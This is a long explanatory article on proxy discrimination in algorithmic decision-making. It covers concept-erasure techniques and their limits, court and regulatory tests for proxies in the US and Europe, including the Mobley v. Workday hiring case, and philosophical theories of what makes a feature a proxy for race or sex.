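Read from right to left, the formula centres the embedding and rescales it so that its numbers are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The matrix P then picks out the part that lies along the line between the two groups' averages. Finally, the formula undoes the rescaling of this part and subtracts it.

On the data used to fit the formula, LEACE guarantees that no linear model trained in a standard way can predict A better than a constant guess. The guarantee says nothing about other models, for the same reason that the residualised version of residence still revealed everything. The results of 2026 show how large the difference is:

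| Test after LEACE | Linear classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Gender in face-recognition embeddings (balanced accuracy) | 48.0% | 96.0% |
| Attributes in photographs of celebrities (AUC) | 0.54 to 0.55 | 0.86 to 0.90 |

The first row comes from Öztürk and colleagues. Their neural network predicted gender with a balanced accuracy of 95.8% before erasure, so LEACE did not reduce its accuracy. The second row comes from He and colleagues, who tested 85 pairs of attributes with embeddings from four models.

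LEACE can still make linear models perform much worse. In the X-rays, about 88% of patients with a chest tube had a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. Erasing the tube therefore also removed much of the information that a linear classifier could use to detect a collapsed lung. Its AUC fell from 0.907 to 0.731, while a neural network's fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. For the linear classifier, collapsed lungs treated with a tube became harder to detect than untreated ones. More flexible models could still detect both the disease and the tube from information that linear models could no longer use.

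He and colleagues propose erasing only the group differences found among people with the same diagnosis. This cut the linear classifier's loss from 0.176 to 0.042. The method deliberately keeps whatever the diagnosis itself reveals about the tube, so it would not satisfy a regulator who wanted independent decisions. After the erasure, neural networks could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUC of 0.77.

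### Erasure that resists stronger classifiers

Newer methods aim to prevent classifiers of any kind from predicting A. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested several earlier methods on text embeddings. After the most thorough of these, nonlinear classifiers could still predict gender or race with accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. Their own method, Obliviator, repeatedly retrains an encoder to reduce a measure of statistical dependence between the embedding and A. With a suitable choice of functions, this measure is zero only if the two are independent. Obliviator reduced the accuracy of the classifiers they tried to about chance.

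The loss of accuracy varied a great deal. One task was to predict people's occupations from short biographies while hiding their gender. With embeddings from an older language model, completely hiding gender noticeably reduced accuracy. With embeddings from a newer one, DeepSeek, the loss was mild, provided that the erasure method also used occupation data. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the loss partly reflects how a given model mixes information about gender and occupation, and not only how the two are linked in the world. Better models could therefore reduce the loss, though not below Zhao and Gordon's bound for an occupation that men and women hold at different rates.

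The loss of accuracy also depends on the sample. When Akbari and colleagues skewed their data so that 80% of happy messages, but only 20% of sad ones, were in African American English, hiding the writer's dialect reduced accuracy more. They think this happened because the skewed sample gave a biased estimate of the true dependence. A bank whose past customers are unrepresentative could have the same problem.

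*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that in some settings, classifiers guessed the hidden attribute with near-chance accuracy after erasure. Erasure was stronger when the method kept fewer dimensions. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) gives conditions for perfect nonlinear erasure, including independence in the whole population, which a finite set of tests cannot establish. Successful guessing proves that information remains, but a classifier may fail only because it is too weak or had too little data.

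*FairNVT* (2026) adds random noise to the part of an image classifier's embedding that carries the sensitive attribute. However, averaging several noisy copies of the same embedding cancels out some of the noise and makes the attribute easier to recover.

Leakage is also a poor guide to whether a model treats groups differently. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) compared image classifiers trained on skewed data with one trained on balanced data. The sensitive attribute was about as easy to detect in the balanced model's embeddings as in the others', although the balanced model was much more accurate for its worst-served group. Transforming features until nothing leaks can therefore severely reduce accuracy while removing information that the model was not using to anyone's disadvantage.

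### Sharma's feature adjuster

Lenders usually drop a feature they judge to be a proxy. Sharma proposes adjusting it instead, so that it passes the distributional proxy test but still helps predict repayment. Length of credit history, for example, can reveal that someone is old. A lender could cap it at some number of years, which would hide which applicants are oldest but still separate short histories from long ones.

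The adjuster learns such changes automatically. It adds a correction to the proxy P, which it calculates from the applicant's other features:

adjusted P = P + g(other features)

Training chooses the function g that minimises

M² + λ × (the average squared correction)

M is a smooth approximation of the highest local rate, meaning the largest share of group members in any region of the adjusted feature. It lets each record belong partly to several regions because a standard training algorithm cannot handle sudden jumps between regions. A smaller λ allows larger corrections and so hides more information about A. The lender needs data on A to train the adjuster, but not to run it.

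Sharma tested the adjuster on simulated data in which 20% of people belonged to the group, using either a neural network or decision trees for g. Three versions of the feature counted as proxies at the stricter setting, with highest local rates of 83% to 95%. The neural network lowered these rates to 40% to 45%, and the trees lowered them to 24% to 28%. When the feature strongly predicted the outcome, the adjusted version kept 68% to 90% of the accuracy that dropping the feature would have lost.

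The other test used the California census data, where education had counted as a proxy for the category "some other race alone". At an intermediate setting of λ, the adjuster lowered the highest local rate from 29% to about 16% and kept about three quarters of education's contribution to predicting income. Random noise did much worse, removing about nine tenths of that contribution while lowering the rate only to 26%. However, education added little to the predictions, since dropping it altogether reduced the AUC only from 0.896 to 0.887.

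A more basic limitation is that the adjuster's correction depends only on features that the lending model also receives. Suppose the adjuster records a credit history of 13 years as 9. A flexible enough model could infer from the applicant's other features that the correction was −4, and so recover the original 13. Taken together, the model's features contain exactly as much information about A as they did before the adjustment. This may partly explain why the model stays so accurate.

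The method is therefore closer to dropping suspicious features than to transforming all features until they reveal nothing. It makes each feature look harmless on its own, as P does in the XOR example.

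## How courts and regulators identify a proxy

A bank may still have to defend its loan model in court even if all the model's features pass a statistical test for proxies. Under US constitutional law, the outcome depends on why the bank chose to use residence. In European law, if residence is inseparably linked to a protected attribute, the decision can be unlawful whatever the bank's reasons. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, the court starts from the gap in approvals, here 20% of group A and 80% of group B, and lets the bank try to justify it.

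### Intention and the veterans' preference

In the 1970s Massachusetts gave military veterans a lifetime preference for state civil service jobs. The armed forces excluded women from most positions, and 97.7% of veterans were men, according to Hellman. Veteran status therefore indicated a person's sex far more reliably than residence indicates group membership in the loan example. But in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the preference was sex discrimination only if the legislature had adopted it "because of", not merely "in spite of", its effect on women. Hellman interprets the decision as relying on the theory that a feature is a proxy only if someone selected it because it correlates with the protected attribute.

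This test catches the lender who picks postcodes to avoid Black customers. It also sensibly excludes sickle-cell screening, since a hospital screens to find a disease, not people of a particular race.

An intent test is harder to apply to a trained model, because the model has no intentions. Hellman concludes that there would be almost no proxies in machine learning on this view, since a person would have to deliberately direct the program to exclude a group. Swisher calls the intent doctrines "essentially useless" for algorithms, though he accepts that the people who build or deploy a system can have discriminatory intent. A court would therefore have to examine those people's choices, such as which features they supplied and whether they kept the model after seeing its results.

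If the bank's managers learn that their model refuses 80% of applicants from group A and keep it because it is profitable, they are acting in spite of the effect. If they had chosen to use residence in order to lend less to group A, the bank would be discriminating intentionally, even though the program would make the same decisions.

In a less obvious case, a bank's analyst reports that 0.03 of the predicted difference between north and south comes from group membership, and the managers keep residence partly because this improves the predictions. They are using residence because it correlates with A, but only to predict default. This could count as a proxy on Hellman's wording, but a court that looked for a wish to disadvantage group A would find none. *Feeney* does not clearly settle the matter, because it concerned a preference meant to reward veterans, and the fact that most veterans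 are men did not help the preference achieve that purpose.

### Conflicting findings about race

American courts also call things proxies for race without agreeing on what makes them so. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* compares three cases.

| Case | Suspected proxy | Finding | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rice v. Cayetano* | Descent from people living in Hawaii in 1778 | A proxy | The rule had the same purpose and operation as a racial one |
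| *Williams v. Dart* | Neighbourhood and arrest history in Chicago | Plausible proxies | Segregation, and an alleged history of disproportionate arrests |
| *EEOC v. Catastrophe Management Solutions* | Hair worn in locks | Not a proxy | A hairstyle is not an immutable characteristic |

In *Rice*, Hawaii let only descendants of the islands' inhabitants in 1778 vote for the trustees of an agency that managed resources for Indigenous Hawaiians. The state pointed out that this rule did not match race. Someone of entirely Polynesian descent could not vote if none of their ancestors had lived in Hawaii in 1778, while a white person with one sixty-fourth of the required ancestry could. The Supreme Court replied that an imperfect match did not make the rule neutral. Two dissenting justices thought ancestry could be a proxy for race, depending on the time, place and history behind the rule. They distinguished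 Hawaii's rule from an old Oklahoma law that used ancestry to exempt white voters from a literacy test.

In *Williams*, a sheriff kept more than 80 people in custody after judges had granted them bail. Four in five of them were Black. The appeals court accepted neighbourhood and arrest history as plausible proxies but was less willing to accept pending criminal charges, because nobody had explained how they would work as one. The article objects that racial disparities in charging are also well documented.

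In the third case, a company withdrew a job offer from a Black woman who refused to cut her locks. The court acknowledged that the hairstyle was associated with race but held that the law protected only immutable characteristics. Neighbourhood and arrest history are not immutable either, so the proxy argument in *Williams* would have failed under this reasoning.

Some of the inconsistency arises because the courts were applying different laws, and because the judges in *Williams* decided only that the allegations were strong enough for the case to continue. Even so, a programmer could not derive a rule for classifying postcodes from these decisions. The article argues that judges present their choices as self-evident, and that the law then leaves programmers free to rely on their own intuitions about race.

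### The inseparable link in European law

In *Dekker* (1990), the European Court of Justice instead regarded pregnancy as inextricably linked to sex, so a decision based on pregnancy was direct discrimination against women. The employer's motive did not matter, and an employer generally cannot defend direct discrimination by showing that it had a good reason.

In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth, Binns and Adams-Prassl turn this case law into a test for models. A claimant has to show proxy capacity, meaning that the suspected proxy is inextricably linked to the protected attribute, and proxy use, meaning that the model relied on the proxy in a way that treated the claimant less favourably.

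The law's idea of capacity differs from most statistical definitions. Suppose half of a company's job applicants are women, and 5% of the women are pregnant. On Datta and colleagues' two-sided measure, the association between pregnancy and sex is only 0.02, compared with 0.16 for residence in the loan example, because most women are not pregnant. Yet pregnancy is the standard legal example of an inseparable link. The court considers whether the people the criterion disadvantages are women, not how many women it disadvantages.

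British courts have made this requirement strict. Everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the protected characteristic, but the criterion doesn't have to disadvantage everyone who has it. In *James v Eastleigh*, a swimming pool gave free entry to people who had reached the state retirement age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men. Men aged 60 to 64 had to pay and women of the same age did not. The rule directly discriminated by sex because everyone it disadvantaged was a man, even though it left other men unaffected.

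The European court has been more flexible. In *WABE* it considered employers' bans on religious, philosophical and political signs. It held that a ban on all visible signs was not direct discrimination, because anyone may have a religion or belief. A ban on only large, conspicuous signs could be direct discrimination, since some religions require a head covering. Some people wear large signs for political reasons, so this ban did not correspond exactly to religion and would probably not have met the British test.

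Weerts and colleagues find that the cases can be linked by a question courts often use, which is whether the criterion would have applied to this person but for the protected characteristic. A man of 62 would have entered the pool free but for his sex. They infer that direct discrimination requires a deterministic link between the criterion and the protected characteristic, while a probabilistic link is enough for indirect discrimination. They acknowledge that no court has stated this explicitly and that courts do not rely on the "but for" question alone.

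This question also separates cases that look alike in the data. In the US census records, almost everyone listed as a husband was male, and almost everyone born in Laos was listed under the same race. The word "husband" refers to a man, so a woman in the same position would be listed differently. It is much less clear that someone's birthplace would have been different but for their race. The European court also ruled in *Jyske Finans* that a person's country of birth does not by itself establish their ethnic origin. Even a perfect correlation is therefore not enough to identify a proxy without an explanation of the link.

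### Where direct discrimination ends

The loan model would probably not meet this test. One in five northerners belongs to group B, and the bank refuses them too.

Some members of group A could still say that they would live in the south but for their group. In the example, 80% of group A live in the north. If group membership caused the difference in where the two groups live, only 20% of the same people would live there had they belonged to group B. At least three quarters of group A's northerners would then live there because of their group, but nobody can tell which ones. This kind of link falls under indirect discrimination, which the bank may try to justify.

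The rare marker gives the opposite result under the British test because everyone who has it belongs to the group. A bank that refused people with the marker would risk liability for direct discrimination if the claimant could also explain why only members have it. The bank would have no general right to justify the refusals, even if their total effect on the group were tiny compared with that of the loan model.

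A proxy must have a significant influence on the bad outcome, but it need not be the only cause or even the main one. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a woman who works at a women-only gym and loses her job for stealing from a bag in the changing room. She could not have been there if she were a man, but the gym dismissed her for theft.

An auditor could detect a model that marks down CVs containing the word "women's" by removing the word from one applicant's CV and comparing the scores. Testing whether a model responds to a feminine writing style, or to skin colour in a photograph, would be much harder, because the auditor would need two inputs that differed only in that respect.

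Proxies made up of several features create further difficulties. An advertising system with precise location data could distinguish visitors to men's and women's toilets in the same building, and might learn to treat them differently without having any data on sex. European courts have not yet decided how complicated a proxy they will accept.

The researchers do not claim that a model is fair if it passes their test. It could still involve direct discrimination of another kind, for example if a manager chose its features out of prejudice. The researchers aim to identify only the clearest cases, which makes their test more convincing but also means that it usually doesn't cover postcode.

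### Effect with a chance to justify it

Disparate impact law doesn't require anyone to decide whether residence is a proxy. In an employment case under Title VII, the plaintiff first shows that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would meet its needs with less harm.

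This test catches cases that the others miss. Swisher describes a widely used American health-care algorithm that gave Black patients lower risk scores because it used past spending to measure medical need. The harm came from building the model to predict spending, which was a poor substitute for medical need whether or not it was also a proxy for race.

| Case | Intention | Inseparable link | Effect with justification |
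|---|---|---|---|
| The bank uses residence to predict default | No | No | Yes, unless justified |
| The bank uses residence to avoid group A | Yes | No | Yes, unless justified |
| A blind hiring model marks down pregnant applicants | No | Yes | Yes, if the harm to women is large enough and unjustified |
| To hide redlining, the bank approves keen southerners and reluctant northerners | Yes | No | No overall gap: 50% of each group approved |

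The table shows whether each test on its own would identify discrimination. The separate European rule against prejudiced decisions would also apply to a bank that deliberately avoided group A.

Plaintiffs must still identify the practice that causes the disparity, a burden that Swisher's proposed ceiling would remove. But Title VII already lets a court treat a whole decision process as one practice if its parts cannot be separated for analysis. Outside employment, a federal court in *Huskey v. State Farm* (2023) refused to dismiss a similar housing claim, which alleged that an insurer's automated claims processing produced racial disparities.

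A more basic objection is that business necessity may be too easy to prove. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) argued that a model trained to predict something relevant to the job will tend to satisfy business necessity because it is designed to predict that outcome. If accuracy is enough, the defence succeeds most easily for models whose proxies predict well, which are the models that raise the problem.

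In the loan example, this would allow even the use of soap brand. About 15.8% of people who buy the brand default, compared with 9.2% of everyone else. A bank that knew only which soap people buy could truthfully say that the brand predicts default, although it does so only by revealing group membership.

James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich replied in *Incomprehensible Discrimination* (2017), written as the opinion of an imaginary court. They argued that once a plaintiff has shown a disparate impact, the employer should have to show that its model's scores are correlated with job performance and explain why. An employer that cannot explain its model cannot rule out that the model works by detecting the protected attribute.

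Under this standard, the bank would lose the soap case because it cannot explain how soap affects repayment. It might win the residence case by showing that job prospects are worse in the north. The reply therefore depends on why a feature predicts the outcome, which is the central question in Prince and Schwarcz's definition. Under disparate impact law, a court or regulator can identify a disparity without naming proxies, but may have to distinguish proxies from legitimate predictors when judging the justification.

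The proposal's weakness is that plausible explanations are easy to find. Swisher notes that an employer accused of using postcodes can cite commuting time or the local labour market. A court would need evidence for that explanation, such as a test of whether postcode still predicted performance among people of the same race with similar commutes.

The search for alternatives can also help with this. In the earlier example, replacing residence with repayment records made the approval rates equal but led to 35 more defaults per 1,000 loans. A court could weigh the additional defaults directly without deciding what residence stands for.

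### The Justice Department's guidance

On July 29, 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi sent federal agencies a memo that applied the idea of a proxy to programmes meant to help disadvantaged groups. Under the Office of the Attorney General's *Guidance for Recipients of Federal Funding Regarding Unlawful Discrimination* (2025), an organisation uses an unlawful proxy when it intentionally substitutes neutral criteria for race, sex or another protected characteristic. It may have chosen the criteria because they correlate with the characteristic, or to advantage or disadvantage a group.

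One example is a university that asks job applicants about "lived experience" or "cultural competence" in a way that evaluates their race. Another is an organisation that recruits in particular areas mainly because of their racial composition. The same criterion can be lawful or unlawful depending on the reason for it. On this view, a scholarship for first-generation college students becomes a problem if its purpose is to raise the share of students from a particular racial group. Higher Ed Dive reported that the memo could upend college admissions.

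The case for the guidance is that a ban on racial preferences would achieve little if institutions could reproduce them with a well-chosen substitute. Bondi also argued that discrimination is wrong whatever its label or purpose, and that preferences disadvantage other qualified people. A supporter might add that anyone who condemns a bank for choosing postcodes to exclude Black borrowers should explain why a college may choose them to admit more Black students. Hellman cites the law professor Brian Fitzpatrick as an opponent of such proxies in university admissions.

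Hellman and the law professor Sonja Starr have argued that institutions may use neutral criteria to increase diversity. Hellman points out that constitutional law makes intention necessary for a proxy but leaves unclear whether it is sufficient. *Feeney* held that a neutral rule was not discrimination without the forbidden purpose, but it does not follow that every neutral rule adopted with race in mind is discrimination. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, like other criticism of colour-blind law, also objects to treating an effort to repair racial inequality as equivalent to racial hostility.

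The memo goes further than *Feeney* requires, as its critics say. Its supporters have a reasonable argument about consistency, but that argument depends on whether discrimination law is meant to stop any use of race or to stop the subordination of particular groups, a question that no definition of a proxy can settle.

Even as a test of intention, the guidance leaves room for dispute about how large a part the intention must play. In *Feeney* the Supreme Court asked whether a legislature had acted "at least in part" because of the effect on a group, whereas Bondi's example of geographic recruitment concerns areas chosen "primarily" for their racial composition. The difference matters because many decisions have mixed motives. Bondi also advised organisations to evaluate whether neutral criteria are proxies before adopting them. Under her definition, organisations cannot tell this from a correlation,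 because it depends on why they want to use the criterion.

The memo's advice is non-binding and concerns diversity programmes rather than lending models, but its reasoning could affect attempts to make models fairer. Suppose the bank replaced residence with repayment records to approve more of group A. Under disparate impact law, a court might expect the bank to consider this kind of alternative. But Bondi warned that "intent to influence demographic representation risks violating federal law". That warning would not apply to a bank that made the same change only because repayment records were cheaper to collect.

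### The retreat from disparate impact

On April 23, 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC deleted its guidance on assessing adverse impact in hiring software. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its rules for recipients of federal funds. The Federal Trade Commission and the departments responsible for housing, education, transport and health have also pulled back from the doctrine. In 2026 the CFPB removed the effects test from its credit rule, and the EEOC moved to rescind its 1978 guidelines.

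The attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Illinois, responded in September 2026 with their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They argue that disparate-impact liability is constitutional and still enforceable, and that neither the president nor a federal agency can rewrite a law passed by Congress. They also defend the doctrine as a way to "smoke out well-disguised intentional discrimination". The guidance creates no new rights, and most states did not sign it. An applicant's protection may therefore depend increasingly on where they live and whether they can afford to sue.

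The retreat from disparate impact makes the word "proxy" more important. When disparate impact applies, a plaintiff can point to approval rates of 20% and 80%, and the bank has to justify the gap whether or not residence is a proxy. Without disparate impact, the gap alone has no legal consequence, so the plaintiff has to show that the bank used residence as a stand-in for group membership. Under the intention test, that requires evidence about what someone at the bank wanted.

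That evidence will often not exist for a trained model, because nobody chose its weights. But a university committee that adds a question about lived experience is likely to have discussed its reasons. An intention test used alone would therefore find more proxies in programmes designed to increase diversity than in models that produce large racial gaps. Someone who thinks the law should prevent only deliberate sorting may accept this result, but the test misses most of the problem for anyone concerned about how machine learning affects protected groups.

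### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading American case on hiring algorithms depends heavily on disparate impact. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software, and none hired him. He sued Workday in 2023. Workday argued that it was a software provider, not an employment agency, and in January 2024 the federal court in California dismissed his first complaint but allowed him to amend it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The court later dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate impact claims proceed.

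The case now includes an explicit argument about proxies. Jill Hughes, one of the other plaintiffs now in the case, alleges that hiring algorithms can detect illness from "proxy indicators" such as medical leave or patterns consistent with treatment and recovery. On June 22, 2026, Judge Rita Lin allowed this claim to continue. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she decided only that the new allegations fell within her permission to amend the complaint. She did not rule that such indicators are proxies for disability.

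Gaps in a person's employment history would be difficult to classify. They can result from illness, but also from redundancy or caring for a child, so they are not inseparable from disability. A model can penalise gaps without anyone intending to exclude disabled people. Hughes's best argument is that the software disproportionately screens out disabled applicants for reasons unrelated to the job.

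Workday denies the allegations. It told Reuters that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits", according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). That would not answer an argument about proxies, because a job qualification can itself be a proxy for a protected trait. The company also said that it tests its products rigorously for harm to protected groups. The plaintiffs cannot check this, because the court ruled in June that attorney-client privilege protects the bias-testing data, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports.

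The age claim faces a separate legal risk. According to HR Dive, two federal appeals courts have held that the age discrimination statute does not allow job applicants to sue over disparate impact. Lin took the opposite view in March 2026 and in July refused to let Workday appeal immediately. If a higher court disagreed with her, older applicants would have to prove intentional discrimination.

In two filings on November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to reject the proposed class actions over race, sex, age and disability, and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Workday argues that employers configure its tools and make the hiring decisions themselves, and that there is no evidence its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened most of the people in that group. It also says the plaintiffs'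 expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages.

If that is right, it is a serious obstacle. Plaintiffs in a disparate impact case do not have to prove that a feature is a proxy, but they still need to know who belongs to the protected group and what outcomes its members received.

Workday also argues, less convincingly, that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Most job applications end that way. To learn whether the software caused a disparity, an analyst would have to compare the rejection rates of older and younger applicants at both kinds of employer. Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

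## Whether proxy discrimination is one relation, a normative label or a cluster of concerns

Courts, regulators and computer scientists may disagree about proxies because they use one word for several things, or because most of them describe a single relation badly. The philosopher Johnson (2025) takes the second view in *The Hard Proxy Problem*. She distinguishes between the practical problem of stopping models from finding new proxies and the "hard" problem of what makes a feature a proxy. If her answer to the hard problem is right, Tschantz found no definition because he surveyed the wrong relations.

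### A history that begins with discrimination

In an earlier article, *Algorithmic Bias* (2021), Johnson defined proxy attributes as seemingly innocuous attributes that correlate with socially sensitive ones. Her new theory drops the correlation requirement. As Hellman describes it, a feature is a proxy for a protected group if its use picks out the people it does because of a causal chain that began with acts of discrimination against that group. In the new paper's subtitle, "proxies aren't intentional; they're intentional", the first "intentional" means deliberate and the second has the philosophical sense of being about something. Johnson wants to know when a decision that uses postcodes is about race, whatever the decision-maker had in mind.

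Johnson's theory covers a complaint that Prince and Schwarcz's definition leaves out. Suppose that 80% of group A in the loan example now lives in the north because southern landlords once refused to rent homes to the group. Under Johnson's theory, residence is then a proxy for group membership, and it remains one even if the bank also records savings, whereas under Prince and Schwarcz's definition it would stop being one.

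Now suppose the groups have since mixed, so that half of all northerners belong to each. The north is still poor because banks refused to lend there when group A lived there. Residence no longer reveals anything about group membership, so Tschantz would not call it a proxy. On Johnson's theory it is still a proxy, because the bank refuses northerners as a result of the old discrimination. This view has some plausibility, since the bank is acting on the effects of a wrong. But a member of group A is now no more likely to be refused than a member of group B, so it is hard to see how the bank is discriminating against group A in particular.

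The theory also makes proxies impossible to detect from data alone. Another city could have exactly the same records even if group A settled in the north because its first members arrived at the northern port. The two banks would train the same model and refuse the same proportions of each group, but only the first would be using a proxy. To tell the cities apart, an auditor would need to know why group A settled in the north. This fits the conclusion of *Algorithmic Bias* that the problem has no purely algorithmic solution. Johnson argued there that carefully collected data can still reflect unjust social patterns, and that discouraging a model from relying on those patterns may make it less accurate.

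A historical theory can also cover too much. Hellman observes that it would make income a proxy for race, because past discrimination helps explain who has a low income. The same is plausibly true in the United States of education, wealth and credit history, which are among the most useful facts a lender has. Unless the theory specifies how much of the explanation must come from discrimination, it will be overbroad in the way Tschantz predicted.

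It is also too narrow in at least one case. Prince and Schwarcz's Facebook group would probably not count as a proxy for genetic risk, because people with a dangerous gene might seek one another's support even in a society that had never discriminated against them.

### Treating a feature as if it were the protected attribute

Hellman concludes that "proxy" has several equally good descriptive senses. Some people use the word for a statistical connection, others for a historical one, and others for a feature that someone chose deliberately. She sees no way to decide which of them is right. Tschantz notes that Hellman herself once used "proxy discrimination" in another sense, to mean selecting one group in order to reach another, as when a law firm hires from the top tenth of a class to find effective lawyers.

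Hellman also doubts that Johnson's theory is purely descriptive. Johnson tests it on examples, and if a case "feels morally dubious", takes that as fallible evidence that the feature is meaningfully connected to a protected group. She replies that such feelings may instead show which features we think the law should treat like race or sex.

She thinks this is the question that matters. Calling P a proxy for A should mean that a decision based on P deserves the same treatment as a decision based on A. That would not necessarily make the decision wrong. US law puts a heavy burden of justification on decisions based on race or sex, and a few meet it.

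This sense of the word depends on its context. In voting, for example, we need to know what voting is for to decide who should count as a proxy. Suppose Sarah cannot attend her club's meeting, so she signs a form that lets Paul vote for her. Paul is her proxy whether or not their opinions correlate. If the rules instead let the club's president choose who votes in Sarah's place, the person chosen would be her proxy under the rules. But there would be good reason not to treat that person's vote as hers, because a vote is supposed to be an exercise of her autonomy.

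Hellman thinks that to understand discrimination we need to know, among other things, what it means to treat someone worse because of a protected attribute. Suppose Jack sincerely rejects race as a reason for hiring anyone, but unconsciously sees a Black candidate, Jamal, as less qualified because of his race. Jack has discriminated by race if "because" refers to causes, but not if it refers to his own reasons. If it refers to reasons, only features that someone chose deliberately can be proxies, as in *Feeney*. The causal reading also allows the statistical and historical accounts.

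Hellman argues that the law protects some attributes and not others because treating people differently by race or sex is more likely to demean them than treating them differently by, say, the first letter of their surname. She combines this with the causal reading and counts a feature as a proxy if the protected attribute affects the decision through it and if using the feature expresses much the same thing as using the attribute.

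She applies this to three cases. The first is a hiring model that marks down graduates of Wellesley. Most people know that Wellesley is a women's college, so excluding its graduates expresses much the same thing as excluding women, which makes attendance a proxy for sex. The second is a university that favours applicants whose parents have no degree because it wants to admit more Black and Latino students. She does not count this as a proxy for race, because the preference is much less likely to demean anyone. The third is lending by postcode, which falls in between. Postcodes are very different from race, but people associate refusing loans by postcode with a racist history, and this affects what the practice expresses.

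The table compares Hellman's theory with Johnson's. Some entries are Hellman's own judgements, and the rest are what the theories seem to imply.

| Feature and protected attribute | Johnson: a history of discrimination | Hellman: a similar social meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode and race, in lending | Yes | Plausibly |
| Wellesley and sex | Plausibly, since colleges used to exclude women | Yes |
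| Preference for first-generation students, and race | Plausibly | No |
| Facebook group and genetic risk | Probably not | Unclear |
| Sickle-cell test and race | No | Probably not |
| A combination of features found only by a model, and race | Depends on its history | Probably not, while nobody knows about it |

The case in the last row is a serious difficulty for Hellman's theory. An obscure combination of purchases has no social meaning, so it would rarely be a proxy in her sense, however accurately it sorted people by race.

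It is unclear how Hellman's account applies to genetic risk, because her explanation of why attributes are protected fits race and sex better. Prince and Schwarcz see the ban on genetic tests in insurance as protection from bad outcomes, which a model can produce without demeaning anyone. Hellman could accept different explanations for different attributes, but then whether a feature counts as a proxy would depend on which law was at issue.

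The causal half of Hellman's theory also has a gap. She defines discrimination as treating someone differently because of one's perception of the attribute. That covers Jack, but not a blind model, which has no perception of anyone's race. When she turns to postcodes, she relies instead on race itself affecting where people live. Her theory needs this broader kind of causation to count models as using proxies at all, but race also affects income, education and much else. The theory must then rely almost entirely on a feature's social meaning to separate proxies from other features.

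### Features that help to make up race

All these theories assume that the proxy and the protected attribute are two different things. The philosopher Lily Hu disputes this. On what she calls a "thick constructivist" view, some of the correlations that a model finds are social facts that define what it is to be Black, rather than just facts about what tends to happen to Black people. If living in a neighbourhood that banks have avoided is part of being Black in America, a bank that uses postcodes is using part of race itself rather than a proxy for it.

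*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* supports this kind of view with the case of Bhagat Singh Thind, an Indian immigrant to the US. At the time, only white people and people of African birth or descent could naturalise. A court in Oregon ruled in 1920 that Thind could, and the government appealed. The appeals court asked the Supreme Court whether "a high-caste Hindu, of full Indian blood", born in Amritsar, was white. The Supreme Court said no and treated the answer as common knowledge. The question gave the Court Thind's caste, ancestry, religion and birthplace as the basis for determining his race.

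If such features partly make up race, causal models of race face what *Modeling Discrimination* calls the modularity problem. A causal model assumes that an analyst can change one variable without changing anything except its effects. That assumption fails for a triangle, because nobody can add a side without adding an angle, even though the sides don't cause the angles. Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued in 2020 that race and gender explain outcomes in a way that traditional causal models cannot represent.

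Other researchers have tried to keep the causal approach. Some replace race with other people's perception of race, while others divide race into its constituents and ask whether any of them causes worse treatment. *Modeling Discrimination* argues that neither proposal adequately solves the problem. The second also implies that, if neighbourhood is a constituent of race, a bank that refuses people because of where they live discriminates directly by race, so its model is not blind to race.

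The objection is much weaker against comparing approval rates than against tests that hold race fixed, because comparing rates requires only a record of how people identify or how others classify them. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* raises a different worry about outcomes, that a programmer who accepts some difference between groups as legitimate may be treating it as innate. But a bank, for example, can accept that group A defaults more often and still think the whole difference comes from past injustice.

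Not every proxy can be part of race, either. In the loan example, a bank that knew only which soap people bought would approve the groups at the same unequal rates as one that knew only where they lived, yet nobody would say that buying a certain brand of soap is part of belonging to group A. Someone who holds the constitutive view therefore still needs a way to tell parts of race from mere correlates, and people may disagree about that as much as they do about proxies.

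Hellman thinks her approach makes the question less urgent. If an employer refuses to hire anyone who uses a wheelchair, the law should treat the refusal as disability discrimination, whether wheelchair use is a proxy for disability or part of it. She admits that this will not settle every case, because some parts of race may not count as proxies in her sense. The distinction could therefore matter for postcode, the best-known case. She calls postcode only a plausible proxy, while someone who accepts Hu's view might call it part of race.

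### What would make using a proxy wrong

If calling something a proxy means treating it like race, there should be a reason why using it is as bad as using race. Alexander and Cole, in *Discrimination by Proxy* (1997), doubted that there always is. They discussed "rational" discrimination, which uses race because race does predict something. As Tschantz summarises their argument, the law forbids this partly to catch irrational discrimination as well, and partly because the open use of race reinforces negative attitudes. Neither reason applies well to a model that finds an accurate proxy without anyone noticing. Alexander and Cole expected someone to notice eventually, but they hesitated to condemn the practice before then and left open whether it might remain acceptable afterwards.

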